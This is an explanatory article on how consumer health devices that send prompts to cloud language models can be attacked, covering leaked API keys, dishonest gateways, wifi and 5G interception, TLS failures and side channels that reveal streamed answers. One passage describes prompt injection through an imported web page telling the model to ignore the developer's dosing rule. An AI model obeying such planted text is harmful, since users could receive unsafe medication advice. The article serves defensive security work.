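# The attack surface of consumer devices that send prompts over wifi or 5G to a fine-tuned language model in the cloud

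## The path of a prompt from device to model, and who can attack it

Many phone apps, wearables and home devices answer questions by sending the user's words, called the prompt, over wifi or a mobile network to a data centre, where a large language model writes the reply. The attack surface of such a product is the set of points where someone can read or alter those words, or use the service in a way its developer never intended. Many of these points are common to anything that connects to the internet. The language model adds others, because it takes instructions as plain text and every answer costs the developer money.

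Most of these models run in the cloud because they are too large for consumer devices. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) puts the weights (the numbers set during training) of a 70-billion-parameter model at about 140 gigabytes. That is far more than a phone's memory can hold and too much for a single 80-gigabyte data-centre processor. Smaller models do run on phones, but they usually perform worse. According to the survey, using the cloud also has a drawback for health products, because clinical details leave the device and data-protection law restricts where they may go.

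A hypothetical home blood-pressure monitor sends each reading over Bluetooth to a phone app, where the user can also type questions. One evening the cuff shows 162 over 95, and the user types, "I forgot my tablet yesterday. Should I take two tonight?" The app sends the question and the week's readings to a model that the developer has fine-tuned on heart-health material. Nothing on the phone or the cuff filters the text, removes names or checks for malicious content first, though a developer could add such a step.

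### What the app sends

The client is the software that sends the prompt, either an app or, in a device that connects by itself, the firmware. It writes a request in a format that many services share, which OpenAI documents in *Create chat completion*. The `model` field specifies which model should answer. The `messages` list holds the conversation so far, and each message has a role: `developer` or `system` for the developer's instructions, `user` for the person's words, `assistant` for the model's earlier replies, and `tool` for data that a program has fetched.

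Developers call their standing instructions the system prompt. The monitor's system prompt might tell the model to explain readings simply, never to change a dose, and to send anyone with chest pain to the emergency services. According to OpenAI, the model should follow developer messages even when the user's messages contradict them. But the model receives both as text in one list, and only training gives the developer's text priority.

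The format contains no proof of who wrote a message. The sender also supplies the whole history with each request, so a dishonest sender can invent an earlier reply by the model or replace the system prompt. The risk depends on who assembles the list of messages.

### Two layouts

In the simpler layout, the client calls the model provider, which runs the model and bills for its use. The client attaches an API key, a long-lived secret that authorises billable requests. In the other layout, the client calls a backend, a server run by the app's developer, which adds the key and forwards the request. The client then needs only an access token, a credential that should expire soon. This is often a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed piece of data containing its issuer, permissions and expiry time.

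Apps use both layouts. In *Mind your key*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 444 free iPhone apps with language-model features and found 60 that sent an API key straight to a known provider and 355 that went through a backend. In one captured direct request, the header contained the developer's OpenAI key, and the body contained the model name, the messages and a request for a streamed answer.

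OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* rules out the direct layout by advising developers never to put a key in a browser or mobile app and always to route requests through their own server. Anyone who extracts the key can run up charges, exhaust the account's quota and possibly reach account data. The direct layout also exposes the system prompt, since the client has to send it with the question, whereas a backend can add it after the request has left the phone.

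A backend that holds the key still needs to check who is calling it and control what goes into each request. Some backends that Gao and colleagues tested answered any caller without requiring a credential. *An Interactive LLM-Based Simulator for Dementia-Related Activities of Daily Living* (2026) describes a research tool whose backend keeps the key on the server and returns only the generated text, but the browser still sends the message history and the model name. A stricter backend would accept only the new question and build the rest of the request itself.

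The monitor's developer chose to use a backend, so the question about the tablets passes through a few more machines than it would in the direct layout.

### From the phone to the end of TLS

The phone sends the prompt over TLS, a protocol that encrypts and authenticates traffic between client and server. The client checks the server's certificate, and the two agree on encryption keys. An attacker positioned between them, called a machine-in-the-middle, can delay or drop the encrypted traffic but cannot alter it without detection. The attacker can read the prompt only if the client accepts a false certificate or the TLS software has some other flaw.

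At home, the next machine is the wifi router, where wifi's own encryption ends. Whoever controls the router therefore handles packets protected only by TLS. 5G's encryption of user traffic similarly runs between the phone and the base station, according to itecspec's *13 Security*, a copy of part of the 5G standard. itecspec's *5 Security requirements and features*, from the same standard, requires every phone to support this encryption, but the phone turns it on when the network signals it to. Beyond the router or base station, the app depends on TLS to protect the prompt across the operator's network and the internet.

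These intermediaries can still see when the phone communicates, how much it sends and, often, to which server. The IETF standard *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026) specifies a way to encrypt the opening message of a TLS connection, which normally includes the server's name. According to the standard, an unencrypted address lookup or the server's numeric address may still reveal the name. With the monitor, an observer could infer from the name alone that somebody in the house is tracking their blood pressure.

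TLS protects the question only as far as the server at the other end of the connection, which may be the backend or a hosting company's machine in front of it. That server decrypts the question, the readings and the access token, so whoever administers it can read or change them.

The backend may then send the prompt through a gateway, a service that puts several model providers behind one address. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a gateway ends the incoming TLS connection, chooses an account with a provider, attaches that account's key and opens a second TLS connection. Between the two connections, the gateway holds the entire exchange in plain text and can change messages in either direction. The caller cannot tell whether the answer is the one the provider sent.

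*VeriRouter* (2026) notes that a dishonest gateway could substitute a cheaper model while charging for the advertised one, favour models from an affiliated company, or insert sponsored content. If the gateway added a supplement recommendation to the reply about the missed tablet, the user would take it for the app's own advice. Honest intermediaries also change text. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) lists software that fills in default settings or inserts policy instructions before a request reaches the model, and notes that the client receives little direct evidence that an answer belongs to the request it sent.

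### At the model, and back

The request reaches the inference server, the machine that runs the model. The server splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with a number. The model processes the whole prompt in a stage called prefill, then generates the answer one token at a time, using each new token as input for the next. The operator of an ordinary inference server can read all of this. The server may also keep intermediate results in a prefix cache and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same tokens.

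The monitor's developer uses a domain model, which is a general language model fine-tuned on data from one field. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights so that its replies come closer to those in a set of example conversations. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* distinguishes full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight and can reach higher quality, from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which costs less and needs less data. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter.

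Fine-tuning can take little work. Google's *Fine-tune Gemini on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes training an adapter for Gemini 3.5 Flash on at most 1,000 example conversations in about 45 minutes, after which the developer calls the tuned model at its own address. OpenAI, however, closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from existing customers on January 6, 2027, though models already fine-tuned will run until their base models retire. A developer starting on the monitor now would have to use another provider or fine-tune an open model.

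NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters* points out that adapters do not duplicate the base weights, so one server can offer many specialised models cheaply. vLLM's *LoRA Adapters*, the manual for a widely used inference server, explains that a caller selects an adapter by putting its name in the `model` field, as if it were any other model. If the monitor's backend copies that field from the client without checking it, a user could request the base model without its heart-health training, or another adapter on the same server. The manual also warns against allowing adapters to load while the server is running, except in an isolated and fully trusted environment.

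The answer returns through the same machines. Anyone who could change the question in plain text can change the answer too. If streaming is on, the server sends the answer in small pieces as the model generates them. Even where the traffic is encrypted, the size and timing of these pieces can still leak information through what is called a side channel. OpenAI adds random characters to the pieces by default to even out their sizes.

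The backend, the gateway and the provider may each keep logs, and anyone with access to them can read the conversation long after the TLS connection has closed. The dementia simulator, for example, records each turn in a cloud database so that researchers can study it. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) points out that passwords and keys pasted into a chat end up in systems built for retention and retrieval. The monitor's user has entered a medical history into the same kind of system.

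### The attackers

The table sets out what each kind of attacker can do to the monitor. It assumes that TLS works as designed.

| Attacker | Can observe | Can change | Stands to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby stranger on the wifi or within radio range | Packet sizes and timing, often the server's name | Can delay or block traffic, but not edit it | Knowledge that someone uses a heart-health service, perhaps hints of the topic |
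| Network operator | The same, for all its customers, linked to their accounts | Can delay or block traffic, but not edit it | Profiles of many households |
| Device owner | Everything the client sends, receives or stores, including any key or token | Every field that the client writes, and the readings | Free use of the model, the developer's secrets, material for a copy of the domain model |
| Thief with a stolen key | Whatever account data the key opens | Nothing in other people's requests, but can send new ones at the developer's expense | Paid model access, to use or resell (LLMjacking) |
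| Fellow customer of the cloud service | Response times, which may show that a shared prefix cache already holds a text | Normally nothing | Clues to other customers' prompts |
| Author of content the device reads | Usually nothing directly | Part of the text that the model receives | Influence over the advice, or a route to the user's data |
| Intruder or insider in the cloud | Prompts, answers, logs and keys on the machines they reach | Requests, answers, the system prompt, perhaps the adapter | Health data in bulk, keys, control of the advice |

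An attacker who writes content that the app imports does not need access to the network. Suppose the app lets users import a letter from their clinic or a web page about diet. An attacker could hide a sentence in that page instructing the model to ignore the developer's rule about doses. This is prompt injection, the use of text to make a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or the user's. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* cites research in which instructions inside retrieved content redirected applications in this way. A monitor that sends only typed questions and cuff readings gives such an attacker far fewer opportunities.

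An intruder in the cloud can reach many users at once, and a service that stores API keys is an attractive target. *ProofStudio* (2026), which describes a browser tool for computer-checked proofs, cites an October 2026 breach at OpenCode Console as a warning about handling users' API keys. The tool holds the keys only in the server's memory, for a default session of 100 minutes, but users must still trust the service while the keys are in use.

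The device owner is the attacker developers most easily overlook, because the owner is also the customer. Gao and colleagues tested apps from the owner's position. They installed their own root certificate on the phones, so that the phones would accept certificates the researchers issued, and sent the traffic through a program that decrypted it. They did not have to break into the phones' operating system or decrypt the apps' code. The method failed on some apps but exposed keys and tokens in many of the others.

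Encryption in transit cannot address this, because it protects a connection from outsiders and the device's owner controls one end. Most buyers of a blood-pressure monitor will never try to read its traffic, but one who does and finds a working API key can publish it. The owner may also be someone other than the user. For example, an employer that manages its staff's phones can install a root certificate on them and read an employee's question about medication.

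The developer therefore has to assume that any request to the backend may come from a script rather than the app. The backend should control who may call the model, how often, and with which system prompt and `model` value, because the phone's owner cannot edit those rules there.

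## Interception over wifi and 5G, and what TLS prevents

An outsider who wants to read the question about the missed tablet must first intercept the phone's packets, either by routing them through their own equipment or by picking them up by radio, and then turn them back into text. Recent research on wifi and 5G has mostly improved the methods of interception, which is easier than many network owners assumed. Whether the outsider can then read anything depends on how the app uses TLS.

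### Passwords and keys on wifi

The usual security standards for wifi, WPA2 and WPA3, encrypt the radio link between a device and an access point, the equipment that broadcasts the network. A home router normally contains one. When a phone joins, it and the access point first establish a shared 256-bit master key. They then exchange four messages and derive a session key from the master key, their hardware (MAC) addresses and fresh random numbers. The session key encrypts traffic between the phone and the access point. The access point also gives every device on the network the same group key, which encrypts messages meant for all of them.

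On most home networks everybody uses the same password, and under WPA2 devices compute the master key from it. Anyone who knows the password and records the four handshake messages sent when another device joins can calculate that device's session key and decrypt its wifi traffic. If the device has already joined, the attacker can forge a message that disconnects it, then record the handshake when it rejoins.

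WPA3 prevents this calculation because its opening exchange produces a master key that a listener cannot work out, even with the password. It does not stop a fake access point, however. In *AirSnitch*, a paper presented in February 2026, Zhou, Pu and colleagues copied a network's name and password and drew devices to their own equipment. The attack worked against all seven home router systems they tried, under both WPA2 and WPA3. A phone that joins a fake access point sends all its traffic through the attacker's equipment.

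Universities and large companies often give each user separate credentials, which generally defeats both attacks. WPA3 also has an option that ties the password to a cryptographic key, so an attacker who knows only the password cannot impersonate the network. A hotel that gives every guest the same password has the same weakness as a home network, but far more people know the password. An open network has no wifi encryption.

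### Three ways around client isolation

Many routers also offer client isolation, which is supposed to stop devices on a network from sending traffic to each other. No wifi standard defines it, so each manufacturer has built its own version. Zhou and colleagues found three ways to bypass it.

An attacker can abuse the group key because every device holds a copy, although only the access point should send with it. The attacker puts a packet for one victim inside a broadcast message, encrypts the message with the group key and gives the access point's address as the sender. The message goes directly to the victim, so the access point cannot block it. Current versions of Windows, macOS, iOS, Android and Ubuntu all accepted at least some packets sent this way.

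An attacker can bounce packets off the router if client isolation blocks traffic by hardware address but not by IP address. The attacker sends a packet with the router's hardware address and the victim's IP address as its destination. The access point passes the packet on because it appears to be for the router, which then forwards it to the victim's IP address.

These two methods let an attacker send packets to the victim. To receive the victim's packets, the attacker copies the victim's MAC address and connects to the same equipment another way, such as through the guest network or a different frequency band. The router's internal switch now associates that address with the attacker's connection and sends the victim's incoming traffic there, where the access point encrypts it with the attacker's session key. If the attacker joined through an open guest network, the access point transmits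 the traffic without wifi encryption. The attacker can capture outgoing traffic in the same way by copying the router's MAC address. The attacker can then forward the captured packets to their destinations, which keeps the connection working and completes the machine-in-the-middle attack.

Zhou and colleagues tested eleven products with isolation switched on: five home routers, two open-source router systems and four devices sold to businesses. They also tested two university networks, and at least one attack worked on each. Group-key abuse and gateway bouncing each worked on all eleven products, at least between two devices on the main network. Address copying captured traffic on every product except OpenWrt, one of the open-source systems, which kept its guest and main networks on separate internal switches.

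The attacks were also fast and hard to notice. On a Netgear router, an attacker with access only to the guest network took over the traffic path of a device on the main network in about two seconds. The victim, who was streaming a YouTube video, saw no significant lag. At one of the universities, the team joined the open guest network and captured incoming traffic for their own device on the protected staff network. In a separate speed test, their equipment relayed a 10-megabit stream with losses of 2 to 7 per cent. The monitor's question and answer are a few kilobytes of text, so relaying them would take far less capacity.

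All three methods require the attacker to be on the network already, or on an open guest network that shares its equipment. The network manufacturer Cisco stressed this in its response, calling them insider attacks and denying that they result from vulnerabilities in wireless specifications or products. That denial is hard to reconcile with the fact that, by the time the paper came out, the Wi-Fi Alliance had revised its Passpoint specification for public hotspots to close one of the gaps that Zhou and colleagues had reported, and the manufacturer LANCOM had added an option to randomise group keys. Cisco is right that the attacker needs network access, however. This requirement matters a great deal in a home, where a stranger outside first needs the password or control of a device indoors, but every hotel guest gets access at check-in.

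The security training organisation SANS points out that the attacks do not break WPA3's key exchange or wifi's AES encryption. The equipment encrypts the traffic correctly but sends it to the wrong device. Network owners can prevent this by placing guests on a separate virtual network (a VLAN), which blocked all of the techniques on a TP-Link access point. Zhou, the researcher interviewed in SecureW2's *A Fake Sense of Security*, says that no single patch exists and that a fix in the standards would take years to reach installed hardware. The monitor's developer cannot control which router a customer uses, and so has to assume that somebody may be able to intercept the traffic.

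### What 5G protects, and from when

A mobile network carries signalling, which connects the phone and keeps track of it, and user data, which includes the prompt. When a phone registers for the first time, it shares no current keys with the network, so the first messages travel unencrypted. *Initial NAS Message Security* (Bartock, Cichonski and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, lists what a 5G phone may reveal at this point, mainly an identifier for the subscriber, the security methods the phone supports and the identifying number of any key it has stored. A 4G phone sends its entire first message unencrypted.

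The phone and the network then authenticate each other and derive keys. After that, 5G signalling must carry an integrity check, a code that reveals tampering, except in emergency calls. Encrypting the signalling is optional. The network also sends the phone's list of security methods back in a protected message, so the phone can detect any earlier change to the list. Bartock and colleagues note that only standalone 5G, which has a 5G core network behind the 5G radio, protects the first message. Non-standalone 5G uses a 4G core and lacks this protection.

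The prompt travels later, as user data, under looser rules. *Assessing the Latency of Network Layer Security in 5G Networks* (Michaelides, Mucke and Henze, 2025) states that operators may choose whether to encrypt user data and whether to check its integrity. Both protections end at the base station. *Secure Integration of 5G in Industrial Networks* (2024) adds that one permitted scheme, the null scheme, sends data as plain text with no integrity check.

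Encryption without an integrity check leaves an opening. *Bit-Flipping Attack Exploration and Countermeasure in 5G Network* (2025) describes how 5G produces a keystream, a long run of bits that depends on a secret key. The sender combines the data *p* with the keystream *k* to get the encrypted text *c* = *p* ⊕ *k*, where ⊕ flips a bit of *p* wherever *k* has a 1. The receiver applies *k* again to recover *p*. Suppose an attacker on the radio link flips a chosen pattern of bits *d*. The receiver then calculates

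(*c* ⊕ *d*) ⊕ *k* = *p* ⊕ *d*

and gets the original data with exactly those bits changed. The attacker never needed the key. Someone who knows or can guess part of a packet, such as the address it is going to, can turn that part into something else. An integrity check prevents this, because the receiver computes its own code from the data and discards any packet whose code does not match.

4G has no integrity check for user data. *5G release 16 without mandatory full rate integrity protection* (Rupprecht, 2020) summarises two attacks that exploited this gap. In aLTEr, an attacker near the victim changed the destination address of packets to redirect the victim to a malicious website. IMP4GT let the attacker read and forge arbitrary IP packets, impersonating the phone to the network and the network to the phone.

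3GPP, the body that writes the mobile standards, responded by requiring 5G phones to support the check at full speed. But operators could still leave the check off, as Rupprecht (2020) noted at the time in *5g with mandatory upip*. A recent version of the standard, School of Specs' *23.501v20.2.0*, still requires this support of phones that use standalone 5G.

Measurements give little support for leaving optional protections off to reduce delay in an app like the monitor's. Michaelides and colleagues encrypted the link between the base station and the core of a simulated network, which added about 55 microseconds, or 5 per cent, to each round trip. They cite earlier work that found noticeable effects from integrity checks on the radio link itself, which could matter for controlling machinery. *Evaluation of Security-Induced Latency on 5G RAN Interfaces and User Plane Communication* (2026)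 found no measurable reduction in delay from using integrity checks alone rather than with encryption. Someone waiting for a language model's answer would not notice any of these delays.

### Fake base stations and forged messages

An idle phone chooses its base station partly from priorities that base stations broadcast, and it cannot authenticate those broadcasts. Lasierra, Garcia-Aviles and colleagues (2026), in *5G-Shark*, built a fake base station from open-source software and inexpensive radio hardware. It copied an operator's settings and advertised itself on the frequency with the highest priority. Phones on commercial 5G networks switched to it even though it did not overpower the real signal. The researchers' own phones were idle, and so open to this attack, almost 70 per cent of the time.

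The fake station asked each phone to identify itself and then refused the connection. Phones act on a refusal before any authentication, and the stated reason determines whether they try again, fall back to 4G or stop using the network. On all three operators' non-standalone 5G networks, every phone tested revealed its permanent subscriber number. Standalone 5G lets the phone encrypt that number, but here too an operator can choose a null scheme, which leaves it unencrypted. A full cycle took about a minute, after which the phone returned to its normal network.

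A fake base station exposes who is nearby and can interrupt their service, but it does not give the attacker the prompt. It lacks the subscriber's secret key, so it cannot complete the mutual authentication that normally comes before any app traffic. Fallback to 4G is a larger concern because 4G does not check the integrity of user data, which makes attacks like aLTEr possible again.

*SNI5GECT* (Luo, Garbelini and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs no fake base station. The attacker's equipment listens while a phone connects to a real base station, works out which step of the connection they have reached, and sends a forged message when the phone expects a genuine one. The researchers tested the attack on four phones and a USB modem, using base stations they ran themselves.

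The equipment captured over 80 per cent of the messages overall, with a higher rate for messages from the base station than for those from the phone. At 20 metres, it caught only about 55 per cent of what some phones sent. Luo and colleagues report a success rate of 70 to 90 per cent for injecting messages from up to 20 metres away. In one test with an amplifier, a forged refusal got through 96 per cent of the time at 5 metres and 84 per cent at 20 metres.

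The team used forged messages to crash a phone's modem, extract encrypted subscriber identities and push phones down to 4G. They also found a new downgrade attack, in which the attacker replays an old authentication request until the phone stops using the base station. A Pixel 7 reconnected at once, while the other phones stayed on 4G for minutes or hours.

The method works only before authentication, because the phone ignores unencrypted forgeries afterwards. It also works only on phones that are just connecting, for instance after leaving a lift or switching off airplane mode. The attacker has to know roughly how far away the phone is, since a timing error of microseconds can spoil the forged message. A forgery can also fail after the phone accepts it. In one experiment, the Pixel 7, which had a known flaw that let it skip authentication, replied to a forged acceptance message. The unexpected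 reply caused an error in the core network, and the base station closed the connection.

Nobody in these experiments read a prompt. They located phones, identified subscribers and weakened connections, all of which can prepare the way for interception.

### Why a correct TLS client gives nothing away

TLS's protections should hold even against an attacker with complete control of the network, according to the current standard, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026).

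The monitor's app opens the connection with a message that contains a random number, the encryption methods it supports and a key share. In the classic form of this exchange, called Diffie–Hellman, the app picks a secret number *a* and sends *g*^*a*, where *g* is a public value in a suitable mathematical group. The backend picks its own secret *b* and replies with *g*^*b*. Each side raises the value it received to its own secret power, and both arrive at the same result:

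(*g*^*b*)^*a* = (*g*^*a*)^*b* = *g*^(*ab*)

An eavesdropper sees *g*^*a* and *g*^*b* but cannot practically calculate *g*^(*ab*) from them. Both sides derive their encryption keys from this shared value and encrypt everything they send after the backend's first reply.

The app has not yet verified whose key share it received. A machine-in-the-middle could send its own share to each side and establish one key with the app and another with the backend. To prevent this, the backend sends its certificate, which links its domain name to a public key, and then a signature made with the matching private key. The signature covers the whole exchange so far, including both key shares. If an attacker has replaced either share, the backend has signed a different exchange from the one the app received, so the signature fails the app's check. The attacker cannot produce a valid one without the backend's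 private key. Finally, each side sends a code confirming that both processed the same handshake, which exposes any attempt to remove the stronger encryption methods.

The signature proves the server's identity only if the certificate is valid. The app, or the operating system on its behalf, has to confirm that a trusted authority issued the certificate, that it is for the backend's domain name and that it has not expired. The authority's own certificate must lead back to a root certificate that the phone trusts.

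The app sends the prompt only after the TLS handshake succeeds. If an attacker interferes with the handshake, the connection fails and the attacker gets no prompt text. An attacker who relays the handshake unchanged gets only encrypted packets, though their size and timing can still reveal some information. TLS also checks the integrity of each piece of data, so the bit-flipping that works on 4G only breaks the connection. An attacker who redirects the packets to another server cannot present a valid certificate from that server.

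A developer can weaken TLS's protection by letting returning clients send data in their first message, a TLS 1.3 option that saves a round trip. An attacker can record that message and send it again, and the backend might then answer the same question twice at the operator's expense. Saving a round trip makes little difference when the model takes seconds to respond, so the service can leave the option off.

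### What lets the attacker in

Rescorla leaves application designers to decide how to interpret certificates. Phone operating systems provide code that does this properly, and an app that uses it unchanged gets the protection described above. An app can lose that protection if somebody overrides the code.

A typical override of certificate checks starts in development, when the app can't connect to a test server because no authority issued the server's certificate. A programmer then adds a few lines that accept any certificate. If those lines remain in the released version, anyone on the network path can pose as the backend. A subtler mistake is to check who issued the certificate but not which domain it names, which lets an attacker use a genuine certificate for their own domain. In either case, the app works normally in everyday use, so to find the fault, the developer has to test whether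 the app rejects a server with a bad certificate.

The phone's list of trusted root certificates can also be a weakness. Whoever adds a root to it can issue certificates for any domain, and apps that rely on the list will accept them. An employer might add one to a work phone, or a fraudster might talk a user into installing one. When Gao and colleagues intercepted traffic on their own iPhones, an added root exposed keys and tokens in many apps, even though the apps' certificate checks were working correctly. Android is stricter. Since version 7, apps ignore roots that the user has added unless the developer chooses to trust them.

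Old software is another source of failure. Zhou and colleagues cite research on flaws in unpatched TLS software that an attacker in the path could use to decrypt connections. Some of these flaws involve session tickets, which let a returning client skip part of the handshake. If a server protects its tickets with a key that an attacker can guess, the client cannot protect the connection by being careful. The July 2026 standard also forbids TLS 1.0 and 1.1, both long outdated. A phone app gets its fixes through the app store, but a device that connects by itself may keep its original TLS software and root certificates. Once those roots expire, the device can no longer verify a genuine server.

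An attacker can also remove encryption by blocking an app's secure connection, if the app then retries over plain HTTP. According to 2025 Google figures quoted by Zhou and colleagues, 6 per cent of pages loaded on Windows and 20 per cent on Linux did not use HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic. These figures are for web browsing, and an app's rate depends entirely on its developer. Both Android and iOS let a developer forbid plain HTTP for the whole app, which removes this fallback.

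Devices that join wifi by themselves are also vulnerable during set-up, when the owner has to give them the wifi password, often over Bluetooth or a temporary network that the device creates. If that channel is unprotected, a neighbour can pick up the password and join the home network, which is enough access for the attacks on client isolation. If the set-up also tells the device which server to use, the neighbour may be able to supply a different one.

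Updates matter even more, because new firmware can replace the code that checks certificates. A device that downloads firmware over plain HTTP and installs it unchecked will install whatever an attacker on the network path sends. The manufacturer can prevent this by signing each update and having the device verify the signature before installing it, however the file arrived. The monitor's cuff has no internet connection of its own and connects to the phone over Bluetooth. TLS does not protect that link, so it needs its own encryption and authentication.

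### Certificate pinning

Pinning limits which certificates an app will accept. The developer stores in the app a fingerprint of the backend's public key or of the authority that issues its certificates. The app still runs the ordinary checks but also rejects any certificate that does not match the fingerprint. An attacker can then no longer use an added root certificate or a certificate that a trusted authority issued by mistake.

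Pinning requires upkeep. If the backend changes its key, every installed copy of the app that has only the old fingerprint stops connecting. Developers therefore include a fingerprint for a spare key, store that key offline and publish a new version well before the change. People who never update their apps can still lose the service. A device that also pins its update server may be impossible to repair remotely, because the new fingerprint has to arrive over a connection that the device now refuses. An outage is also a safety risk if people consult the app about their medication.

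Pinning is worth considering for the monitor mainly when someone else manages the user's phone, such as an employer who can install a root certificate. If the app already checks certificates properly, pinning adds little protection against a stranger on hotel wifi, who cannot add a root certificate to the phone. Pinning the issuing authority rather than a single key makes routine key changes easier, but the app will then also accept any other certificate that authority issues for the domain.

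The phone's owner can bypass pinning because the fingerprint and the code that compares it are both on the phone. The owner can modify the app or change the result of the comparison while the app is running. This takes more skill than installing a root certificate, so pinning discourages casual inspection, but it cannot keep an API key secret from a determined owner.

### Traffic recorded now and read later

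An attacker who cannot read the monitor's traffic can still store it. TLS 1.3 offers some protection through forward secrecy, in which both sides use temporary secrets for the key exchange and then discard them. Someone who later steals the backend's private key cannot use it to decrypt the stored traffic.

Forward secrecy does not help if the key exchange becomes breakable. The recording contains *g*^*a* and *g*^*b*, from which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work out the shared key. This matters for prompts that contain information such as a medical history, which can remain sensitive for decades. The usual answer is a hybrid key exchange, which combines a traditional method with a post-quantum one, designed to withstand quantum computers. *Transport Layer Security (tls) Internet Drafts*, a list of working documents at the IETF, includes a design by Stebila, Fluhrer and Gueron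 that is intended to stay secure as long as at least one of the combined methods does. Both the app and the backend have to support the hybrid exchange. Post-quantum signatures are less urgent, because forging a certificate in ten years does not decrypt a connection that ended today.

AI has made the timetable less certain. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. It also describes a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the cipher that protects most TLS traffic. Neither attack affected any system in use. A cryptographer quoted in Willison (2026) considered the timing fortunate because the world is still choosing its post-quantum methods and can discard the weak ones.

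By December, the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report cited in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal also cites a Financial Times report that unpublished findings at the two companies had prompted the agency's warning, and says that RSA-2048, a method widely used to sign certificates, remains unbroken. No published result lets an attacker read a correctly configured TLS 1.3 connection. Because the unpublished findings are unknown, the monitor's developer would do well to turn on hybrid key exchange now and make sure that an update can replace any of the app's cryptography.

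### The monitor on hotel wifi

The monitor's user takes the cuff on a trip and, in a hotel room, types the question about the tablets. The hotel gives every guest the same wifi password. Another guest has used it to get into the path of the user's traffic, either by setting up a fake access point or by copying MAC addresses.

The phone looks up the backend's address before contacting it. The attacker can forge the reply and send the phone to a nearby laptop instead. The app then starts a TLS handshake with the laptop.

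If the app checks certificates correctly, the laptop cannot impersonate the backend. A certificate the attacker made fails because no trusted authority issued it, and a genuine certificate for the attacker's own website has the wrong name. The attacker can copy the backend's real certificate, which is public, but the laptop cannot produce the signature needed to use it. The app closes the connection before it sends the question, the readings or the access token. It tells the user that it cannot connect securely and does not retry over plain HTTP. The attacker can still let the real connection through and collect encrypted packets, or block it and leave the user without an answer. Blocking does some harm here, so the app should store basic advice about missed doses on the phone.

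Now suppose the developer left in the code that accepts any certificate. The handshake with the laptop succeeds, and the app sends its full request, including the user's access token. The laptop opens a second TLS connection to the real backend and forwards the request, which looks like one from an ordinary customer. The attacker reads the question and a week of blood-pressure readings, and can keep using the token until it expires.

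The answer also comes back through the laptop. If the model advises the user not to take a double dose, the attacker can rewrite that sentence before it reaches the phone. The app then shows the altered advice as its own, with no visible sign of the change. Switching to mobile data would make it much harder for the attacker to intercept the connection, but the app would still accept a false certificate from anyone who managed it.

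## What encrypted traffic reveals about a conversation

If the device's app checks certificates correctly, an attacker on the same wifi network gets only encrypted packets. Both the attacker and the user's internet provider can still record each packet's size, direction and arrival time. Researchers have used such recordings of streamed answers to guess a question's topic and sometimes to reconstruct much of the reply.

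### Why TLS hides words but not sizes

TLS divides data into pieces called records and encrypts each one. Its current ciphers combine the data with a keystream, much as 5G does, so the encrypted text is exactly as long as the original. An integrity code and a short header add a fixed number of bytes, *C*:

size of ciphertext = size of plaintext + *C*

A streaming server often sends each token in a separate message, which lets an observer work out the length of each token. If the server sent the whole answer at once, the observer would learn little more than its total length. Suppose the monitor's answer begins "Do not take two tablets." The tokens might be "Do", " not", " take", " two", " tablets" and ".", which are 2, 4, 5, 4, 8 and 1 characters long, counting leading spaces. The observer gets these lengths by subtracting the fixed overhead from the size of each message. Some services resend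 the entire answer so far with each new token, so the observer instead subtracts each message's size from that of the next.

### Token lengths and timing

Many sentences fit any list of lengths. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) counted 795,600 ways to complete "She has a ___ and a ___" with one four-letter and one five-letter noun. To choose between candidates, they trained a language model to turn lists of lengths into sentences. They used sample answers from the target assistant as training data, because chatbots reuse stock phrases. When the model guessed a sentence, it also used its guess for the previous one as context. It accurately reconstructed 27 per cent of answers and inferred the topic of 53 per cent. The attack worked at the time on services from OpenAI and Microsoft.

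Even when the lengths are hidden, an eavesdropper can still observe the timing. Many servers speed up generation with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all together. The server keeps the tokens up to the first disagreement and continues from there. Predictable text therefore arrives in quick bursts, and unusual text arrives more slowly. In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) used these delays to distinguish topics such as medical advice and coding with over 90 per cent precision on open-source systems. On the ChatGPT and Claude of that time, they could infer the user's language or distinguish between specific messages.

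Random variation in a model's wording protects some systems far more than others. An abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* describes an attack that identified which of 50 known prompts a user had sent. When the wording varied little, accuracy ranged from 78 to 100 per cent across four kinds of speculative decoding, compared with 2 per cent for guessing. When the wording varied more, accuracy fell to 24 per cent for one kind but stayed at 99.6 per cent for another.

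### Whisper Leak

An observer may be able to identify a conversation's topic without reading its words. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether someone watching encrypted traffic could pick out conversations on one chosen topic. They used a language model to write 100 phrasings of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each phrasing 100 times to each of 28 commercial models. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, once each. They added random extra spaces to make every query unique, so that stored answers would not distort the timing.

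The researchers trained three kinds of classifier on the packet sizes and arrival times: LightGBM, which combines many decision trees; an LSTM, which is a neural network for sequences; and a version of the language model BERT that processed sizes and times as if they were words. For each test, they held back 20 of the 100 phrasings so that the classifier was tested on wordings that were not in its training data.

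Recall is the share of money-laundering conversations that the classifier flags, and precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about money laundering. A stricter threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. The area under the precision-recall curve averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 100 per cent on this measure, and random guessing would have scored just under 50 per cent here because the two groups were similar in size.

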